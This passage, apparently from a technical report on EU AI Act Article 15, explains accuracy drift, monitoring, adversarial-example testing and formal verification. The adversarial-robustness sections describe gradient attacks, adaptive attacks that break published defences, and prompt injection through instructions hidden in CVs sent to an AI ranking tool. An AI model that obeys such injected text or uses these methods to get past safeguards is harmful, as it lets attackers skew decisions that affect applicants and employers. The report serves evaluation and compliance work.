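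In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a shift over time when they tested Google's screening system. They tested it on 115,973 older mammograms from five British screening services, then on 9,266 new cases at two of those services, without affecting anyone's care. They had set the thresholds using data from around 2016, but the new cases were from late 2023 and early 2024. At first, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further examination, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

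The system still distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Researchers measure this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. In an analysis of individual breasts, the AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. But the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, partly because of newer machines. Even among machines from one manufacturer, Hologic, the system's recall rate in the older data was 10.9% on a newer model and 6.3% on an older one.

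Changing the decision threshold can't recover every loss in performance. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease on one public set of images and tested it on 1,744 images from another. Its sensitivity for disease that needs a specialist fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, while specificity rose slightly. The AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795, so the model also ranked patients less accurately on the new images.

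Agreement with expert grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.873 to 0.455, and new thresholds raised it only to 0.583. Without a contrast adjustment before grading, agreement fell to 0.326, so a careless installer could greatly reduce it without changing the model. This was a small research model, and the experts who graded the two sets used different protocols, so a commercial product might lose much less.

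The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%. The Philips machine had the opposite problem. A model's performance can also change in ways that matter to doctors without much change in the AUC. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned identical tissue slides on different machines. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the scanner affected how well the scores matched the actual probability of disease. A doctor who treats a score of 70% as a 70% chance of cancer could be misled on one machine and not on another.

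### Consistent performance over time

Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Nolte and colleagues suggested low variance as a measure. A provider who uses it has to subtract the variation that comes from the test itself:

real variance ≈ variance of the measured scores − average sampling variance

If the hospital checks 500 images a month and the classifier's true accuracy stays at 94%, the sampling variance is 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Monthly scores between 92% and 96% would then be normal, even though nothing had changed. If the measured scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, subtracting the sampling variance would leave a standard deviation of about 2 points in the true accuracy.

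Variance is also a flawed warning signal because it treats a rise in accuracy the same as a fall. The hospital could instead raise an alarm whenever the monthly score is more than three standard deviations below 94%, or below about 90.8%. If accuracy suddenly fell to 88%, the alarm would have a 97% chance of going off in the first month. If accuracy fell to 92%, the alarm would take about six months to go off on average. The hospital could detect this smaller fall sooner by checking more images or combining results from several months.

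The draft standard requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during use and apply the same thresholds as before release. The frequency depends on the risk assessment, with more frequent checks for high-risk applications. At scheduled re-evaluations, organisations must document how the network and its surroundings have changed.

Monitoring in use can find changes that nobody thought to test for, such as a machine that did not exist when the provider designed the tests. The main difficulty is that correct answers arrive late. In the older data, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to find out who had cancer. In the live trial they couldn't wait that long, so they used the recall rate as a substitute and reviewed it after about two weeks. They aimed to keep the system's rate within 2 points of the first human reader's. After they changed the threshold, one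 service met the target and the other was still more than 5 points above.

The recall rate is a useful early warning, but a high rate doesn't establish that the system is wrong. More of the women might have cancer, or the human readers might have become more cautious and recalled more people. Kelly and colleagues saw signs of both, along with large swings from week to week. The live trial contained only 73 cancers found at screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points for a single group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers, which means screening 10,000 to 15,000 women. A small hospital might need years to collect that many cases, so providers will probably have to combine data from many customers.

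Some warning signs can be detected without diagnoses. In the Swiss study, the median score was 3 on the Philips machine, 8 on the GE and 10 on the Siemens. Plotting the scores by machine could have revealed the difference within weeks. But the screening programme and its radiologists did not know about it at first, even though the software was licensed for all three machines.

AESIA recommends that providers supply dashboards and alerts, and that a system shut down automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a safe time. Deployers need enough training to recognise and report worsening performance. In breast screening, shutting the system down would mean going back to having two radiologists read every mammogram, which would be much harder for a hospital that had cut its staff because of the software.

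Monitoring can also show that a system has to change for its performance to stay consistent. The British system's recall rate rose well above the target in the first weeks of live use, although its threshold was the same as on the older data, and the researchers had to change the system to correct this. If a provider promises never to alter a product after sale, the product's performance may therefore drift.

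### Feedback loops

A system that learns from its own results can drift even if the world stays the same. If the CV-ranking tool learns from recent hires, it gets no information about applicants it ranked too low for an interview. Its accuracy among the people hired may look excellent while it overlooks many good candidates.

Under the draft standard, if a system keeps learning, its provider must test each updated network on both the earlier and the current data and record the results. For the ranking tool, the provider could keep a fixed set of CVs from two equally qualified groups. Suppose the first group fills 55% of the top places at launch, 60% after the first retraining and 66% after the second. Because the CVs have not changed, the shift must come from the tool.

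The fixed set does not reveal whether the tool is learning from its own past rankings or from something else, such as a change in what employers want. To find out, an employer could interview a few applicants at random, whatever their rank. The provider could then train one version on the usual data and another on the random interviews alone, and compare them on the fixed set:

loop effect = first group's share with usual training − its share with random interviews

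If the two versions give 66% and 52%, the tool's influence on its own training data is a likely cause of the difference. The provider would need many random interviews to make this comparison. If an employer holds 20 a month and finds 6 suitable candidates, the true share is probably between about 12% and 54%, so the provider would have to combine results from many months or employers.

Article 15(4) mentions feedback loops only for systems that continue to learn after sale. Nolte and colleagues point out that a fixed model can also change the data it receives, and that its provider may have to deal with this under the general duty in paragraph 1. For example, applicants may learn which phrases the ranking tool scores highly and add them to their CVs. The tool would then become less accurate without any retraining, but its score on the fixed test set would stay the same. Detecting the decline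 would require testing the tool on new CVs that a recruiter has judged independently.

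## How is resistance to adversarial examples tested?

Testing resistance to attacks means searching for inputs that fool the system, such as the jacket that hides people from the lift's detector. Most published tests use image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, so the methods are easiest to explain with images.

### Robust accuracy and the threat model

*Robust accuracy* is accuracy under the worst permitted change to each input. For a test set of n images:

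robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min_δ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, f is the model and δ is any permitted change. The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the altered image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula takes the minimum over all permitted changes, an image scores 0 if any one of them fools the model. δ can be zero, so robust accuracy can never exceed *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on unaltered images.

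The figure is meaningless without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Some attackers want one particular output, like the applicant who wants to be in the top 5. Others are satisfied with any mistake, and they are harder to resist because they have more ways to succeed. But a test that counts every mistake will include some that hardly matter, such as labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

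Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's structure, internal numbers and defences, rather than a "black-box" attacker, who sees only the outputs. A job applicant could gain white-box knowledge if the ranking tool runs on a language model that anyone can download, because she could study a copy.

Tests usually limit how far the attacker may alter an image's pixels. A computer stores each colour value in an image as a number from 0 to 255. Under the most common limit, written ℓ∞ = 8/255, the attacker may change each value by at most 8, which a person would barely notice. Another limit, ℓ2, applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

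These limits are convenient for mathematics but don't describe an attack on a lift very well. A passenger can't adjust individual pixels in the lift's camera, but he can wear a coat with a strange pattern, which changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. A high score at 8/255 would be weak evidence that the detector can cope with the coat, so the lift maker should base its tests on what passengers can do rather than on the limit researchers use.

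### How testers search for the worst change

Testers can't try every permitted change to an image. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible values, so there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. Testers therefore have to search for changes that cause errors, and most use the model's gradient as a guide.

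The tester first chooses a *loss function*, a formula whose value rises as the model moves away from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a slight change would increase the loss. The tester moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit, and repeats:

next image = Proj(current image + α × sign(∇L))

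In this formula, ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size, and Proj pulls the image back within the limit. The method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per image. If the model gets the final image wrong, the tester has found an adversarial example.

Testers who choose their own settings may choose weak ones, even unintentionally. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks with fixed settings into a suite called AutoAttack. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, the third looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and the fourth doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

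This matters because two attacks with the same success rate can fool a model on different images. Suppose each attack fools a model on 30 of 100 images. If they are the same 30, measured robust accuracy is 70%, but if there is no overlap, it is 40%. Croce and Hein used the suite to retest more than 50 models with defences. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that, in all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had, often by more than 10 points. *Auto-ART* is a review of the field by a researcher who also promotes his own testing tool.

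### Why every score is an upper bound

Suppose a provider tests a classifier on 1,000 images. The figures are invented.

| Test | Images still correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 940 | 94% |
| Standard suite | 640 | 64% |
| Standard suite, then an adaptive attack | 410 | 41% |

An expert studied the classifier's defence and designed the adaptive attack to overcome it. Measured robust accuracy fell from 64% to 41%, although the classifier did not change.

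A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists for that image, but one may also exist for images where the tester's attacks failed. The true robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 41%, and a better tester might reduce the measured figure to 20% or to zero. The provider would need a mathematical guarantee to establish a minimum.

Testing more images makes the estimate more precise, but it still measures how the classifier performs against the wrong attack. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the standard suite's result runs from about 61% to 67%. With 100,000 images, it would shrink to about 0.3 points either side of 64%.

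The same result can also produce different percentages depending on the denominator. The classifier's robust accuracy is 41%, so it misclassifies 59% of all test images under attack. But the attacks succeeded on 530 of the 940 images it originally got right, an attack success rate of 56%. Someone who compared one product's 56% attack success rate with another's 59% misclassification rate could easily think the first product was better, even if both had performed identically.

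On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, some models have scored lower under adaptive attacks than under standard ones. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on the leaderboard's main test under AutoAttack, the standard attack, which would have put it first. An adaptive attack then reduced its score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second behind a model with 73.71%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The leaderboard's maintainers describe standard and adaptive attacks as complementary. Standard attacks make models comparable, while adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

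### Defences that later failed

Many published defences have failed when other researchers tested them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A defence can do this by including a step that has no gradient, adding randomness, or making the calculation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

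Better attacks reduced the accuracy of six of those seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients kept 47% and 15% accuracy. Both used *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples. The paper came out in February 2018, more than two months before the conference opened. A company that had built one of those defences into its product would have had very little time before the better attacks appeared.

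Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- Attacks with one step work better than attacks with many.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attacker with no limit on the permitted change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger permitted change does not make attacks more successful.

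Each of these warning signs suggests that the attack is broken, not that the model is robust. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit could replace it entirely, so the attack should always succeed. But a model can show none of these signs and still not be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases.

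By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, but those results could still greatly overstate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and overcame all of them. One defence, added to an adversarially trained model, had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. This fell to 0.16%, and the model would have been more robust without the added defence. Another defence was claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks but detected none.

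The developers of these defences had mostly reused attacks that had worked against something else. Tramèr and colleagues also used known techniques, but fitted them more carefully to each defence. When they contacted the developers, all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which is awkward for a regulator because the test result then depends on the tester's skill and persistence.

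More defences failed in 2025. *Diffusion purification* uses an image generator to clean an input before the classifier processes it. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in how earlier testers calculated gradients and handled randomness. The defence's robustness then collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can also hide gradients under certain settings, so some of its published scores were too high.

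Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 whether AI agents could break defences without human help. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as tidy exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21% respectively. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. If agents learn to design adaptive attacks reliably, strong attacks will become cheaper both for providers testing their systems and for real attackers.

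### The best results on RobustBench

The table gives the best results for four combinations of image set and permitted change. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The first two rows come from RobustBench and use the best attack known for each model. The last two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of 186 models on the leaderboard, and use AutoAttack alone.

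| Images | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse models hold the last two records. Adaptive attacks lowered the scores of three other MeanSparse models by 2 to 3 points, so these two records are probably a little too high as well.

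Models have become considerably more robust to attack. An ordinary model on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.0% under attack. The best-known model from 2018 gets 44.04% right under attack, about 30 points below the current leader. However, training the leader took 300 million extra synthetic images, and it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test set under attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

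These scores also cover only one kind of change at a time. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A provider who cites a RobustBench score for a component has shown that it resists one kind of change, on pictures that probably don't resemble the inside of a lift.

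### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest average loss after an attacker has made each example as bad as possible:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's internal numbers and E for the average over the training data. A model trained on the worst version of each image may lose accuracy because it has to ignore faint patterns that are usually helpful but that an attacker can alter. Tsipras and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that this loss is inherent. Pang and colleagues argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile accuracy and robustness.

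Bunzel found that robust models' clean accuracy was, on average, between 7.7 and 29.5 points lower than that of the best ordinary model, depending on the image set and the permitted change. Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared only models with the same design, the average gap was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. Even this comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures for the ordinary models came from different papers with different training methods.

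The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. Robust models on ImageNet averaged 62.56% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024. One system on RobustBench, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the leaderboard's ordinary model, although it has to run two large networks. Most existing robust models still lose some clean accuracy, especially on harder tasks, but the loss isn't fixed, and not every provider has to accept it.

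This affects compliance because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and cybersecurity. Suppose the maker of an image classifier must choose between an ordinary model that fails on every attacked image and a robust model that is somewhat less accurate. The two make equally many mistakes when the share of images that attackers alter is:

break-even share = accuracy lost ÷ (accuracy lost + robust accuracy)

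On ImageNet, the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 91.0%, which is 12.2 points higher than the most robust model's. The robust model makes more mistakes overall if attackers alter less than about 16% of images, a break-even share calculated as 12.2 ÷ (12.2 + 62.1). On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model is only 1.1 points below the leaderboard's ordinary model, and the break-even share is about 1.5%.

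The rarity of attacks is relevant to the risk assessment, but a provider can't simply trade away the whole robustness requirement for a few points of accuracy. A provider could use this calculation to argue against a robust model, since attackers rarely alter 16% of inputs, but it weights all mistakes equally, and attackers choose the ones that benefit them. An entry gate with face recognition that lets in every well-prepared impostor is not secure just because impostors are rare. Paragraph 5 also requires resilience against attacks, whatever their effect on average accuracy. A cheaper solution often exists outside the model, such as the lift's light barrier.

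Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 leaves unclear what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, combines the two. A model that falls from 94% to 64% under attack has the same robust accuracy as one that falls from 70% to 64%, although the second is much less sensitive to attacks. A provider therefore needs to report clean and robust accuracy together, for the same version of the model. Otherwise it could advertise the accuracy of the ordinary version and the robustness of the protected one.

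### What changes for language models

There is no agreed measure of a small change to text. If an applicant changes the year of her first job from 2009 to 2019, she alters one character but removes ten years of experience, so her ranking should change. Adding five hundred words of hidden text is a much larger alteration, but it does not change her real qualifications, so her ranking should stay the same.

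Attackers of language models seldom use tiny changes. They write prompts that get around the model's safeguards, as *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper argues that developers cannot even approximate the full range of possible attacks, because there are too many combinations of inputs, outputs and uses, and companies that buy a model often have little access to its inner workings. Without a defined set of permitted changes, robust accuracy cannot be calculated, because its formula takes the minimum over that set.

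Testers usually report an *attack success rate* instead, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. This rate depends heavily on effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker succeeds 18% of the time within 10 attempts and 87% of the time within 100. Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers improve by learning from failures, but some targets may resist every attempt. In one experiment that Talluri reviews, a better attack raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%. In another, automated attackers succeeded 60% to 80% of the time with about 20 queries.

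An applicant can usually submit only one CV per vacancy, but she can apply to a hundred employers that use the same tool, or practise on a similar model first. The maker should therefore report how often attacks succeed at several levels of effort. An attacker who can try again may succeed through randomness alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that one image defence gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time on the same unaltered image, so an attacker only had to keep submitting it.

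A successful attack is also harder to define for text. If a tester tries to get harmful advice from a chatbot, somebody has to decide which answers are harmful, and a judge who counts more answers as harmful will report a higher success rate. The ranking tool is easier to test, because a CV is either in the top 5 or not.

Prompt injection through instructions in a CV is probably the most important attack on the ranking tool. Talluri cites two benchmarks for AI agents. In AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. In InjecAgent, GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of 1,054 cases. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

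The two benchmarks also measure different things. An agent that gets confused and abandons its task has performed worse, but the attacker may not have achieved their goal. Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", so a provider should measure both performance loss and attacker success.

For the ranking tool, the maker could take 500 CVs that normally rank outside the top 5, add an injected instruction to each, and count how many reach the top 5. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the maker should also resubmit the 500 unaltered CVs. If 40 of the altered CVs (8%) and 10 of the unaltered ones (2%) reach the top 5, the attack accounts for about 6 of the 8 percentage points. The maker should also run CVs without injected instructions through the same safeguards and count how many are wrongly rejected, because a filter could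 stop every attack simply by rejecting every CV.

### The adversarial clause in draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The draft ISO standard on statistical methods has a two-sentence clause called "Measuring adversarial robustness". According to the clause, testers can measure adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input. They can create the change with methods including PGD and the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step along the gradient.

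Both sentences use "can", and in standards only "shall" creates a requirement. The clause omits adaptive attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the size of the permitted change. It treats a single-step attack and PGD as equal options, although Athalye and colleagues explain that attacks with many steps are strictly stronger in a white-box test. The provider of the invented classifier could follow the clause by using the single-step method, find that 800 of the 1,000 images are still classified correctly, and report a misclassification rate of 20%, whereas the adaptive attack gave 59%.

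The list also includes "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques", which researchers use to study how a model works internally. They may help an expert design an attack, but they aren't a standard way to produce one. The committee seems to have added the clause late.

Other parts of the draft are more demanding. They describe adversarial testing as one way to measure a performance drop, so the draft's rule on setting thresholds in advance applies to it. The organisation must also document any tool or algorithm it used to generate test data, which should include the attack, so an assessor could at least find out whether the provider used a single-step method. But the clause is of little use for language models, because a "fixed maximum input perturbation" requires a way to measure the size of the change.

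### What a test report must state

An assessor who receives a claim of "64% robust accuracy" can't do much with it. To rely on the result, the assessor needs a report that states:

- the exact version of the system, including which filters and other safeguards were switched on
- what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and why this matches the product's use
- where the test inputs came from, how many there were and how the tester selected them
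- each attack, with its settings, number of steps or attempts, and random restarts
- who designed the adaptive attacks, how long they spent and what they tried without success
- clean and robust results on the same inputs, as counts as well as percentages
- how often the safeguards rejected honest inputs
- the pass mark, and the date on which the provider set it
- which later changes to the system would require a new test

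The adaptive attacks deserve the most attention, because a provider can easily make a weak test look thorough. "We ran an adaptive attack" could mean three weeks of work by an outside specialist or an afternoon with a downloaded script. Tramèr and colleagues criticised one evaluation for running only 20 to 40 steps with no repetitions, and noted that repetitions alone can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. A report should therefore give the model's accuracy at increasing numbers of steps. If accuracy is still falling at the highest number, the tester stopped too early.

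The report should also plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Accuracy should fall to zero when the size of the change is unlimited. If it levels off at 30%, the attack has failed and the assessor should distrust the whole curve. For a language model, the plot can use the number of attempts instead of the size of the change, although no number of attempts guarantees that an attack will succeed.

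Test scores alone are not enough for a system whose attackers keep inventing new prompts. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose *assurance cases*, structured arguments that connect each claim about a system to the evidence for it and to known objections. The maker of the ranking tool might claim that its filter stops hidden text, cite the test results, and record the objection that applicants can put the same words in a visible career summary. If someone later finds a new trick, the maker must add it as an objection and either answer it or withdraw the claim. This works only if the maker is honest about the objections, so an assessor should be suspicious of an assurance case that lists none.

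The provider should also keep every adversarial example it found. The assessor can rerun all 530 successful attacks on the invented classifier within minutes and confirm that each one works. The 410 images on which no attack succeeded are much harder to check, because the assessor would have to attack them again, preferably with someone more skilled than the provider's own tester.

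## Can resistance to adversarial examples be proved?

In the invented test of 1,000 images, no attack fooled the classifier on 410 of them, but a better tester might still find one that does. A proof would rule that out, because it covers every permitted change, including those nobody thought of trying.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a stated size alters the answer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, a paper on building models that are easier to certify, use this definition. Attacks can only overestimate robustness and proofs can only underestimate it, so for any given model and permitted change:

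certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If the provider could prove robustness for 300 of the 410 images, the true figure would lie between 30% and 41%. The other 110 images would remain undecided.

### A proof on a tiny network

Suppose a small network reads two sensors in the lift's doorway and decides whether to hold the doors open. The readings x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, and the network calculates:

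h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The doors stay open if the score is positive. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so they stay open. Now suppose an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.1. Formal verification works through the network in order:

1. Bound the inputs. x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Carry the bounds through the first layer. h₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.4.
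3. Carry them through to the score. The lowest conceivable score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.
4. Check the decision. Even the lowest score is positive, so no shift of this size can close the doors.

If the attacker can shift the readings by 0.2, the same steps give a lowest score of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.3. No pair of readings produces this score, so it does not show a failure. The calculation combines the smallest h₁, which occurs when both readings are low, with the largest h₂, which occurs when x₁ is high.

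The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is greater than or equal to x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.3. The score is positive in both cases, so the doors stay open.

With shifts of 0.3, there is nothing to prove. Readings of 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of −0.1, and the doors close.

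Splitting soon takes a lot of computation, because each "max" step that could go either way can double the number of cases. Thirty such steps can produce more than a billion cases. The best tools calculate tighter bounds than these, which leaves fewer cases to split.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The four steps above are sound but incomplete, since they could not decide the case with shifts of 0.2. Adding the splits makes the method complete for networks built from such "max" steps.

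Incompleteness mostly hurts the provider, who may fail to get a proof for a model that is in fact robust. Unsoundness is worse for everyone else because it produces false proofs, which do occur in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which thirteen tools tried to prove or refute thousands of claims about neural networks. The organisers penalised the winner, α,β-CROWN, for one wrong answer and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, for 94. Five tools had no penalties, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

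The organisers can't catch every false proof either, because they penalise one only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while the next best reported 123. The set's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, which made false proofs harder to catch. ACT may have been better than the other tools, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so some of its 200 proofs may be false.

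An assessor can check a counterexample in seconds by running it through the model, but a "proof" is usually just the tool's verdict. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having tools output a checkable proof. Until then, an assessor could run a second, independently written tool on the same problem.

Rounding causes another difficulty, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. The organisers now check them in a fixed software environment, which makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't remove the problem. The lift maker should therefore verify the version of the model that runs on the lift's chip.

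ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It provides a methodology but sets no pass mark. According to ISO's draft of Part 3, formal methods can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under "locally varying conditions", meaning changes around a given input, while statistical methods explore more widely. Part 2 also covers the effects of changing a model's arithmetic when a company installs the model on new hardware.

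### How large a network can the tools handle?

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets of problems from the 2026 competition. Parameters are a model's internal numbers.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
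| Malware detection | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Small images, transformer models | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small images, convolutional models | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not certified accuracies, because the designers of some image sets left out the easy cases. The last row is also less impressive than it looks, because it contains only 18 problems, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. A tool that can handle one altered pixel in a huge network may fail when every pixel changes.

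Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. The transformers have only two or three layers and fewer parameters than some of the aircraft-parts models, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems involving them undecided. Today's language models are based on transformers. One that ranks CVs may have thousands of times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, so nobody can verify it this way at present.

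Verification of small networks has improved considerably. The collision-warning problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids the size problem by treating the model as a closed box. Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for the method, which works as follows:

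1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify all the copies and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If 916 of 1,000 copies get it, p is about 0.9 at 95% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius within which the answer cannot change:

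R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. R is an ℓ2 distance.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud, and succeeds once half of it gets another label. The worst case for the provider is a flat boundary with every wrong answer on the far side, because moving the cloud straight towards it turns right answers into wrong ones as fast as possible. If a share p of the cloud is on the near side, the centre is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. The attacker has to move the cloud that far to tie the vote, and at least that far under any other arrangement.

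With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, this is very little. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker changes each by the same amount d, the total distance is d × √150,528, or about 388d:

d = 0.64 ÷ 388 ≈ 0.00165

One step on the usual 256-level scale is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so d is about 0.4 of a step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attack that changes every value by one step, even though nobody would notice it. The same radius allows a change of 163 steps to a single value, but few attackers would want that.

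More copies help only up to a point. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, R would be only about 1.9 with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The method is also slow, since a lift camera that takes ten pictures a second would need 10,000 classifications a second to vote on 1,000 copies of each picture.

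The guarantee applies only to the voting system, so a provider who certifies that system and then ships the ordinary model has proved nothing about the product. The guarantee is also statistical. At 95% confidence, each image carries up to a 5% risk that the certified radius is too large because of chance in the sampled noise. Formal verification with a sound tool doesn't carry this risk.

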